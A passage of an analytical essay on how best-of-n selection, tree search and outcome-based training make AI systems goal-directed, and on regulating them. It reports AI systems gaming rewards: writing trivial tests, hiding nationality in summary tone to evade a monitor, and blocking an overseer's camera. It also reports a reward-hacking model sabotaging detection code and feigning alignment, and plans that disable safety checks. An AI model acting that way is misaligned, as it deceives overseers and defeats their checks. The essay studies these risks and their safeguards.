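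MEG depends on which variables we measure. It is zero for an outcome that the decisions can't affect, so a proposer whose outputs nobody uses has no goal-directedness towards passing tests. A system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

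Easy tasks also provide little evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the MEG of the best policy for that goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour would have done well. MEG also describes behaviour only in observed situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate real goals from accidental ones, and swapping the scorer is one such intervention. Their experiments were small, and they expect MEG to become impractical to calculate for large systems.

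Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. They estimate R* by testing those abilities separately. A weak model that does its best can therefore score 1, and a strong model that makes little effort can score much lower.

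In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so the model needed to measure repeatedly. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but used only one measurement per block and built a shorter tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

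Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by having a tower collapse partway through construction and seeing whether the model rebuilt it or gave up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were also more willing to rebuild. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that a model's effort does not always match its ability.

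The researchers ran the models without search or selection, but their formula can be used to estimate what selection might do. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm by fully using its measuring skill but averages 16.2 cm, for a GD of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. If the operator has it build several towers from the same blocks and keeps the tallest, the average might rise to 16.9 cm and the GD to 1.06. Everitt and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign that someone has misjudged the model's abilities. Here, the extra height comes from the selector, which can compare finished towers. To score the whole system fairly, R* would have to include the selector's abilities, and selection would have to be left out if the score is meant for the model alone.

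This distinction matters for proposals to control agency inside a model. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) describe agency in terms of how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues goals. They propose training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect these traits in a model's internal activity, and then adjusting that activity to turn each trait up or down. They haven't tested this. Even if it works, it would measure and adjust only the language model, so an operator could set the model's persistence to the minimum and still run it in a loop that keeps retrying until the task is done.

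Good results also don't show whether selection makes a system goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave helpfully when doing so serves those goals. With a selection loop, it is also unclear whether the model or the scorer is responsible for the success.

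### The argument that the danger lies in the plan

If a system's goal can lie outside its model, using a model without goals may not be enough to make the system safe. People in AI safety were arguing about this long before language models could write useful plans. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not try to maximise any utility. It shows a route, and the user decides whether to take it.

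Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that this works for driving directions because people can judge them. A plan for something much harder could have far more consequences than a person could check, and the program would have to choose which of them to mention. In a 2021 discussion, the researcher Richard Ngo raised the possibility of a system that makes plans for hypothetical goals without wanting to achieve any of them. Yudkowsky argued that most of the danger would remain, because it comes from the search for plans that work.

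*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, applies the idea to a pretrained language model that only predicts text. A user asks the model for help getting as many paperclips as possible, and it outputs a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on the replies. The program behaves like an agent even though the model never had a goal.

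Put together, the argument has these steps:

1. For a sufficiently hard goal, some of the most effective plans involve harmful means, such as disabling a safeguard or taking control of resources, because these help with almost any goal.
2. A process that ranks plans only by how likely they are to succeed will favour such plans over less effective ones.
3. Carrying out a plan has the same effects whatever produced it.
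4. People can't reliably recognise the harmful plans by reading them.
5. Choosing plans by predicted results is therefore dangerous, even if the proposer has no goals.

The third step is hard to dispute if the plan is complete. It is less certain if the plan leaves decisions for later, because whoever makes them can still change the outcome. Whether the other steps hold depends on the task, the candidates and the scorer.

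### A plan that disables a safety check

Suppose a company asks a model for plans to speed up a factory. One plan in 1,000 disables a safety check. The plans that disable it succeed 90% of the time, and all others succeed 30% of the time.

If the company can try each plan in a simulator and takes the first that succeeds, the share of disabling plans rises from 0.1% to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.2997), or 0.3%. As before, more attempts don't raise the share further under this rule. But if a scorer forecasts each plan's chance of success and the company takes the plan with the highest forecast, it will choose a disabling plan whenever the pool contains one.

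| How the company chooses | Chance that the plan disables the check |
| --- | --- |
| One plan, no selection | 0.1% |
| First plan that succeeds in the simulator | 0.3% |
| Highest forecast among 10 plans | 1.0% |
| Highest forecast among 1,000 plans | 63% |

The scores are correct here, because the disabling plans really are three times as likely to succeed. A more accurate scorer therefore makes the outcome worse. Unlike in over-optimization, the result that the scorer predicts does improve, but the scorer was not set up to measure the harm.

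The example also assumes that no safe plan is as good as a harmful one. Suppose instead that 1% of the plans leave the check alone and succeed 95% of the time. A pool of 1,000 then contains ten of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.004%. The scorer will almost always choose one of these safe plans, so strong selection makes a disabling plan much less likely than it was without selection. The argument therefore depends on its first step. Selecting by results is dangerous where harmful means have an advantage, which seems more likely for goals that people have found hard to achieve by acceptable methods.

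### How far the candidates limit the danger

The strength of the argument also depends on which plans are in the pool. Google Maps ranks routes by their results, much as a selector ranks plans, but every candidate is a drive along existing roads, so searching among them can't produce a plan to close a road to other traffic. A base model is less restricted, but best-of-n still makes a rare plan at most n times as likely. With ten candidates, the company gets a disabling plan about once in 100 tasks, or about once in 100,000 if the base rate is one in a million.

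An operator who draws ten samples from a model of human writing considers only ten fairly ordinary plans. This is a good answer to the claim that every search for effective plans is extremely dangerous, which often assumes a search over all possible plans. Drawing few samples is a much weaker limit if the system searches step by step, because selection raises the chance of an unlikely step each time, and these increases multiply. Suppose disabling a check takes three steps, and the model proposes each of them a tenth of the time. Drawing ten candidates at every step can complete the sequence 28% of the time, compared with 1% for choosing among ten finished plans. Reaching 28% requires a scorer that rates the early steps highly before they produce any benefit.

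A small n also protects an operator less as proposers improve, unless developers make them less likely to suggest harmful plans. A more capable model may propose disabling the check more often, and one with outcome-based training may have learned that such shortcuts are rewarded. If a model writes a disabling plan once in 50 attempts, best-of-10 returns one 18% of the time.

Human review can also help. A person who reads the chosen plan may notice that it disables a safety check, especially if the plan openly includes that step. The danger is greater when the harmful step is hard to see, and a scorer that also rewards plans for getting approval would favour hidden harmful steps over obvious ones.

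Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* goes further and treats agency as separate from optimization power. A commenter objected that this is clearly false under any reasonable definitions of the two. The random mouse example suggests that both are partly right. More draws made the system both better at reaching the cheese and more goal-directed, so optimization power and agency are closely linked in the system. Veedrac's claim does hold for the mouse itself, whose goal-directedness stayed at zero throughout.

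### What training adds

The factory's preference for disabling safety checks disappears when its loop stops running. Training, by contrast, can create a tendency that continues without any loop and appears in tasks unrelated to the training. Anthropic reported a case of this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by a method the developer didn't intend.

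The researchers started with a pretrained model and trained it further on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew such cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests for other kinds of bad behaviour rose sharply at about the same time, although no reward had encouraged those behaviours.

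When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in roughly half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

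When the researchers made a small change to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat but became much less misaligned elsewhere. This suggests that the broader misalignment came largely from what cheating implied about the character the model was playing. The researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn by supplying the tricks and picking vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that such generalization can happen but not how often it does in ordinary training.

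Training methods other than reinforcement learning also have this effect. Boddy and Joseph cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of misaligned examples made models misaligned more broadly.

Generalization of this kind requires a change that carries over from one task to another. Training can make such a change because the model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes cheating on tests more likely can also change how the model answers a question about its goals. Best-of-n does not change the weights. If a base model cheats in 1% of its patches and the scorer rates those patches highly, the system may return cheating patches for most bugs, but the model is no more likely than before to sabotage a different project.

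A weaker version of the effect might occur within a single task. When a step-level search keeps a dishonest action, the action stays in the context, and a model trained to continue text may then continue as a dishonest person would. Clearing the context would end the effect, unless the operator had saved the attempt for later prompts or for training.

The comparison is also less favourable when the proposer has already had outcome-based training. If that training has left it with a tendency to deceive, selection with a scorer that rewards convincing reports of success could make deceptive outputs much more common, even though the scorer did not create the tendency.

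### How a predictor could become an agent

Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen and MacDermott, want to avoid both problems with Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that the dangers they describe require all three, so removing any one should prevent most of those dangers. Their design removes goal-directedness and restricts the system's actions to reporting probabilities. In their terms, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained only to give accurate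 probabilities has no preference about which answer turns out to be true.

Agency could return in several ways, most directly if a user adds it. A program could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question.

Predictions can also change what they predict. A published election forecast, for instance, may affect the election. If training rewarded the system for long-term accuracy, it could do well by making the world more predictable. Even without such a reward, several different forecasts might each come true if published, and choosing among them would give the system some influence over events.

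Finally, one of the theories in the world model might contain a hidden goal, meaning it explains the data well but gives answers that serve some other purpose.

Bengio and colleagues would train the system on a fixed set of data, with an objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers, to prevent it from learning to influence events. Each question should have a single correct probability, so that the system can't choose an answer for its effects. If a question assumes something impossible, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so the system should refuse to answer. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which rules out self-fulfilling forecasts. The system would keep no memory between questions.

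They argue against hidden goals by relying on a preference for simple theories. As with Cohen's imitator, longer theories start with less weight, so a hidden goal that takes 10 bits to describe makes the theory 1,024 times less likely. They expect real hidden goals to need many more bits and to make the theory's predictions worse.

That protection works best if the system averages over its theories. A theory with about a thousandth of the weight can then change a reported probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But if an operator generates 1,000 plans, each from one theory drawn at random according to its weight, and picks the plan with the highest score, there is a 62% chance that at least one plan comes from the theory with the hidden goal. That plan may score highest, so selection can undo much of the benefit of a small initial weight.

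Most of the other safeguards address goals that might arise inside the predictor and do little about a loop that someone builds around it. Clearing the predictor's memory doesn't help if the scaffold keeps its own record. A system that accurately estimates which plans will work would also be an excellent scorer, and in the factory example a more accurate scorer made the outcome worse.

For this case, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail. A second copy of the system would estimate the probability that an answer or action causes harm under any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block it if the probability is too high. In the factory example, a guardrail that blocks 99% of the disabling plans and no other plans would reduce the risk with 1,000 candidates from 63% to about 1%. But if the operator responds by drawing 100,000 candidates, the risk returns to 63%, because a larger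 search is more likely to find the guardrail's errors, just as it is more likely to find a scorer's.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and to spend extra computation on suspicious cases. They also propose refusing requests whose assumptions are extremely improbable, since a capable system might find loopholes there. However, the full design was still a research plan when they published it, and its core methods had worked only on much smaller problems. They don't expect technical measures to be enough, because a user can deliberately turn a predictor into an agent, so they also call for laws and international agreements.

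## Whether limits on training should also cover selection at deployment

A law against outcome-based training would restrict how developers change a model's weights. It would not affect an operator who samples a thousand plans from an unchanged model and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. Whether the law should also cover that operator depends on the reason for limiting outcome-based training, and the people who have proposed limits give different reasons.

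### Limits on training alone

Brandes (2024), in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, wants AI companies to stop using open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. Brandes accepts training on human feedback, because it makes a model more helpful without adding much to what it can do, and also accepts systems that call a plain language model many times. In the discussion below the essay, Brandes considers even "trees of thought", a form of tree search, relatively safe if the underlying model is plain.

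Brandes argues that a model trained to imitate human text is under little pressure to exceed human ability, and that nothing has trained it to plan far ahead or lie strategically, because each call only continues a text. People can also read the reasoning that passes from one call to the next. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards planning, and it rewards any reasoning text that leads to a right answer, so the text may stop showing how the model got there.

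These reasons are more convincing for chaining calls than for selecting among them. A scorer that ranks attempts by their results creates pressure to do better than the people the model imitates, and it favours whatever reasoning text comes with a high score. But best-of-16 makes a misleading explanation at most 16 times as likely, while training can develop a private code over thousands of updates. The difference Brandes relies on is real when selection is weak, but it shrinks as the system draws more candidates and selects at more steps.

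One commenter objected that people will turn any capable model into an agent anyway, since this takes only a prompt telling it to keep pursuing a goal with its tools. Another preferred to reach a given level of ability with a weaker text model and more reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, because more of the work would be readable. Brandes replied that staying below a dangerous level of ability should come first, and comparing ways to reach a given level second. By that standard, Brandes should also object to selection if it could bring a plain model to the dangerous level.

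### Imitation plus a predictor of long-term results

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In process-based systems, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. Developers optimize outcome-based systems as a whole for their final results.

One of the essay's examples is a business adviser. The outcome-based version learns to make trades, launch products and hire people by training on the returns that such decisions earned. The process-based version imitates actions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, judged in advance to be good. Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a version in between, which imitates human decisions but uses a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose among several actions that look about equally good.

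This third adviser is best-of-n with an imitative proposer and a learned scorer. Stuhlmüller and Byun don't say how many actions it should compare, but they write that we would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based with small amounts of outcome-based optimization. Choosing among four plans seems like a small amount, since it at most quadruples any plan's probability, but choosing among 1,000 does not. With 1,000 plans, it would also be hard to keep the condition that every candidate looks good in advance, because a supervisor who has to approve them all will probably read each one less carefully.

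They also expect developers to face pressure to move towards optimizing for outcomes. A developer can nearly always improve a single metric by optimizing the whole system for it, but the parts then lose the separate roles that made them understandable. For the business adviser, an obvious next step would be to train the proposer on the plans the predictor rated highest.

### Hidden deliberation

In a reply collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Holden Karnofsky describes another version of process-based supervision, which he supports. The trainers pick one of the AI's steps at random, have the AI generate a few alternatives, and rate them by how good they seem, without knowing how they would turn out. The AI could still do something harmful, but training would never reinforce the harmful act for having worked.

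Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that Karnofsky's definition of process-based supervision allows a lot of hidden computation. An AI could think for five hours with no internet access or human contact, while nobody can see what it is thinking, and then propose sending an email. The system would still count as process-based as long as the trainers rate the proposal without carrying it out and use the rating to adjust only the thinking that led to it. Byrnes suspects that Stuhlmüller and Byun's version differs because it relies on limiting the amount of hidden computation.

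The two versions therefore lead to different rules for selection. Those five hours could include a best-of-1,000 search or a large tree search. Karnofsky's version would permit either search because no real result has changed the weights, but a rule that limits hidden computation would restrict both, even if nobody had trained the model on outcomes.

Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version does what it is meant to do, which is to stop training from gradually reinforcing small acts of power-seeking that nobody notices. His main doubts are that an AI that learns to think well in isolation may still develop long-term goals of its own, and that the method may limit the AI's abilities too much. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. If the AI cares only about its rating, the auditor has to be able to recognise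 this as the one useful proposal among perhaps a million that look similar.

The second doubt is less serious for selection from a model that imitates engineers. If a fifth of its proposed emails are useful and the scorer can't distinguish them from the rest, the selected email will still be useful a fifth of the time. Long training against the same scorer could lower that rate by teaching the model to write emails that only look useful. Byrnes says his criticism assumes future systems that learn mainly by reinforcement learning, and that it may not apply to language models.

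### Training with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected sum of later rewards.

An early action therefore gets credit for any later reward it makes possible, even if it did so by spoiling a later evaluation. MONA instead favours the action that maximises

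reward now + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards have no effect on earlier actions. The agent can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer at the time.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad code that passed them. With MONA and the same rewards, it earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

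In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any hint of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got almost every decision right and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised a very low ratio of debt to income. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little money was left. The MONA model got about 70% of decisions right, and changing the nationality on an application barely affected them.

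In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that could end the task. When Farquhar and colleagues let the optimization look further ahead, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, which the fully myopic agent did not do.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would foresee, such as "move 37" by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still notice most exploits and correct the rewards. They expected this to stop working with much more capable systems.

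### What the same principle would require of a scorer

Selection can produce exploits of the same kind. Suppose a base model writes trivial tests in 10% of its attempts at the programming task, and its code passes 95% of the time when the tests are trivial and 50% of the time when they are thorough. If the operator repeats the whole task until the code passes, 17% of the returned attempts will have trivial tests. If the operator settles on a set of tests first and then repeats only the coding step, the share stays at 10%, because the success of the code can't affect the choice of tests. The lesson from MONA therefore applies to selection too, although selection has a much weaker effect than training. If the operator fine-tuned the model on whole attempts that passed and the model copied them perfectly, the share would reach 73% after five rounds.

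Selection alone could reproduce most of the exploit in the loan task. Suppose the model usually decides by cash flow, but one summary in ten has a tone that reverses the decision. A single attempt is then right 66% of the time. If the operator instead draws 16 summaries, they can keep one that leads to the decision favoured by a repayment predictor whose inputs include the applicant's nationality. When cash flow would give the wrong decision, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 summaries reverses it, so overall accuracy rises to 94%. A law that covered only the model's training would miss this, because the weights haven't changed and each summary is one the model might have written anyway.

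Farquhar and colleagues showed in an experiment how easily outcomes can re-enter the approval signal. They passed a loan summary to a frozen model, let that model make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval in place of an overseer's judgment of the summary. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, even though the training was still myopic.

They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

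1. The overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or for real, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
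6. The agent finishes the task for real, which makes the method the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second kind to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. A selector could use it too, by having a person or a model score each proposed step before the system carries it out.

The revenue predictor in Stuhlmüller and Byun's business adviser is closest to the third. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and forecast a high reward, without the overseer learning why. Similarly, a revenue predictor could score a plan highly because of a harmful step that its supervisor hasn't spotted.

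The same principle restricts how developers train the scorer. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah exclude scoring steps by working backwards from results, and the paper lists Math-Shepherd among the excluded methods. This restriction would make selection during a task less effective. In Agentic Monte Carlo, such selection was reliably better than best-of-n only when the value function had learned from outcomes.

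The scorer can consider some consequences. In the discussion of the post, Shah suggests that the overseer of a computer-using agent should see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that a click opens, because this seems safe and prevents simple mistakes. But human scores alone don't make a search myopic. If a tree search passes the approval of later steps back to earlier ones, it can find early steps that make later ones look better than they are.

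### What existing laws count

Most existing rules for advanced models depend on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reviews these rules. The EU AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a test of company revenue.

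Selection at deployment doesn't count towards these thresholds, because they measure only the computation that goes into training. As Ord reads the EU law, inference does count if it takes place during training, for example when a developer generates many solutions and trains on the best. It is less clear how a regulator would treat a company that runs best-of-n for its customers and months later trains a model on the selected outputs, because the same computation both served customers and produced training data.

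In Ord's example of how selection could undermine such a threshold, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pretraining. At that rate, 10,000 times more inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times more pretraining, so the model could match one trained with about 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Ord adds that current techniques often stop helping after a few tenfold increases, and the results in earlier sections suggest that the scorer largely determines when that happens.

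According to Ord, AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, had a rating of 5,185 with tree search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The weights were the same in both cases, so a training threshold would apply equally to the professional-level player and the far superhuman one.

The EU rules partly account for this. Ord notes that the code of practice for advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute, and that the EU's AI Office can designate a model as risky because of its capabilities. SB 53 has no such option. Ord recommends that regulators judge a model by what it can do with a large inference budget. This would make a big difference to safety tests, because a model that rarely completes a dangerous task may look fairly safe when tested once but could succeed more often than not when given many attempts and a reliable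 scorer. Testing a model with the selection that people will use would address much of the problem without restricting selection.

The supply of chips also limits heavy inference. If each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. Strong selection is therefore more likely to matter first for a few valuable or dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But Ord points out that operators can spread inference over many smaller data centres, which makes it harder for governments to monitor.

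A 2025 draft of an international agreement to delay superintelligence caps both training and post-training. Without the post-training cap, a long reinforcement learning run on an existing model might not be covered. That cap could also apply to fine-tuning on selected outputs if the run were large enough. Selection alone would not count towards either cap, though the AI chip monitoring proposed in the draft might reveal very heavy inference.

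### Rules about planning and autonomy

Other proposals start from what an agent does. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, including those built without reinforcement learning. They also think testing is unlikely to reveal this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

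*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes these agents as able to think and act strategically over long periods. A program could fit this description by repeatedly generating plans, carrying out the one with the best long-term forecast and revising it as events unfold, even if its model was trained only to predict text.

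However, the proposal applies only to sufficiently capable agents, so it needs a criterion for deciding which agents qualify. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that the only specific criterion Cohen, Kolt and colleagues suggest is training compute. A model trained with modest compute but used with very strong selection could therefore count as a long-term planning agent and still fall below a training-compute threshold.

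Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without consulting a person. He assumes that developers can remove actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a weapon, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands of actions is safe. Regulators would allow T actions in a row once there is good evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions is very safe. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. When the agent reached the limit, it would stop or consult a person.

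He considers limiting inference compute but rejects it as insufficient. The relation between inference compute and ability is poorly understood and varies between methods. Several operators may run the same search without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one of them finds a dangerous loophole. It is also unclear what counts as one run when a system can store results and use them later. An agent can also fine-tune itself on good sequences it found by searching and then produce them without search.

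His own proposal has problems too. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, every added step multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten, so experience with shorter sequences covers less and less of what the agent might do. He also suggests that the count could leave out internal reasoning and other steps with little outside effect, but an agent could then compare a million plans internally and use only one counted action, when it sends the chosen plan to a customer.

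### Three rules applied to five systems

The table applies three simplified rules to five systems. The first bans outcome-based training of the proposer, the second bans capable long-term planning agents, and the third limits how many outside actions a system can take without a person involved. All five systems start with a base model.

| System | Ban on outcome-based training | Ban on long-term planning agents | Limit on autonomous actions |
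| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-16 patches, chosen by unit tests | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if tested in isolated copies |
| Best-of-1,000 plans, chosen by predicted long-term revenue | Allowed | Banned if capable enough | Allowed, if people carry out the plan |
| Tree search scored by human approval | Allowed | Depends on how far ahead it plans | Allowed, if a person approves each real action |
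| Retries on live websites until one works | Allowed | Usually allowed | Stopped at the limit |
| Nightly fine-tuning on winning attempts | Banned | Depends on the task | Allowed, but the evidence of safety goes out of date |

The ban on training stops only the nightly fine-tuning, and only if its definition of training includes fine-tuning on successful attempts. Otherwise, the operator might say that the model is only learning to predict text.

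The revenue system comes closest to the danger described in the previous section, where the highest-scoring plans for a factory disabled a safety check. Only the ban on long-term planning agents can stop it. A limit on autonomous actions doesn't help if employees carry out the plan, because the system's only action is to print a document. The employees might notice a harmful step, but their involvement helps only if they understand the plan.

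Live retries show the opposite pattern. Each attempt may take a few minutes and involve no long-term planning, so the harm comes from repetition. If an attempt takes 30 actions and the limit is 100, the agent can make three full attempts before it has to ask someone. If 1% of attempts do some harm, the risk up to that point is only about 3%. The limit works only if the agent has to count actions across attempts instead of restarting the count each time.

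The human-approved tree search is the hardest to classify. If a person judges each step in advance and the system takes the highest-scoring one, the design closely resembles MONA. If the system searches 20 steps ahead for the sequence that will earn the most approval, it has an incentive to influence the later judgements. None of the three rules clearly separates these two designs.

### The difficulty of limiting selection in general

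Selection is easy to add. Hwang and colleagues steered OpenAI's models without access to their weights, and best-of-n needs only a short program that calls a model several times and ranks the answers. A company that sells access to a model can look for many copies of the same request, but a customer can reword them or spread them over several accounts. If someone runs a downloaded model, nobody else sees the requests.

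This is a good reason not to expect a law to stop all selection, but a weaker reason to leave large companies unrestricted. Hwang and colleagues found that strong selection on long tasks is expensive. Developers and large operators also keep records and face losses if a court rules against them. Osogami accepts that malicious users would get around his limits and relies on penalties for companies that break them.

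A general limit on selection would also ban a lot of useful checking. Running unit tests on 16 patches and discarding the failures is selection, as is choosing the draft with the fewest factual errors. Safety filters work the same way. If 1% of a model's answers contain dangerous advice and a filter catches 90% of those, then redrawing whenever the filter flags an answer reduces the share to about 0.1%. A cap on the number of candidates would make that protection less reliable.

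The number of candidates is also hard to define. If a model writes ten alternatives within one long piece of reasoning and returns the last, an auditor might count that as one attempt. A developer could draw four candidates at each of 100 steps and report n as four. Distillation, which trains a new model on the selected outputs, can hide selection completely because the new model needs only one attempt. An auditor could compare the number of tokens generated with the number returned, but long reasoning would raise this ratio even without selection.

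### Narrower limits

A rule could instead target the uses of selection that add most of the risk. The simplest such rule would treat training on selected outputs as outcome-based training. Any law that restricts outcome-based training needs a rule like this, because otherwise a developer could produce the banned model through distillation. Developers could still run tests on candidate patches. The main difficulty would be recording where training data came from, which is manageable for a company's own transcripts but much harder for text from the web.

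Such a rule should probably also require new safety tests when an operator saves lessons or prompts from successful attempts. These don't change the weights, but they can affect every later task. For example, saved coding strategies made the agent tested by Shao and colleagues much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A limit on irreversible actions would address the live retries. The agent could try any number of candidates in a copy or simulator, but would need permission to send an email, spend money or delete a record. This would be a small restriction in programming, where copies are easy to make, and a much larger one in sales or customer service, where most actions affect someone outside the system. The limit is also fairly easy to audit, because outside actions pass through tools that can keep a log, and Osogami's list of permitted actions could mark which ones need approval.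 However, it does not address harmful plans that people carry out themselves.

For selection at deployment, the most relevant limit is on how far ahead the scorer evaluates outcomes. A regulator could allow scores based on whether a patch passes today's tests, but require separate human approval when a system ranks plans by their predicted effects over months or years. An auditor could check the scorer's training data and the period its labels covered, which seems easier than counting candidates. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee harmless methods, since a plan can raise this month's revenue by disabling a safety check. The rule would also make it harder to use AI for long-range planning, one of the uses that Stuhlmüller and Byun most want to encourage. They would have the system rely on human foresight for such planning, which is safer only if people can judge the plans.

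The number of selection steps matters because the bounds for each step multiply. A rule could limit the largest possible increase in the probability of any whole sequence to a factor of, say, about 1,000. An operator could then choose once among 1,000 candidates, three times among ten, or ten times between two. Such a limit is more sensible than a cap on n alone, which might allow a choice between two candidates at each of 100 steps and so raise a sequence's probability by a factor of up to about 10^30.

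Such a limit would also remove most of the benefit of selection on long tasks. In the earlier 100-step example, best-of-4 at every step made success almost certain. An allowance of about 1,000 covers best-of-4 at only five steps, which would leave the success rate below five in 100,000. Enforced as a ban, the limit would stop the harmless coding agent as well as the dangerous planner. Regulators could still require operators to report how many choices a system makes and among how many candidates, so that safety tests use the same amount of selection as the deployed system.
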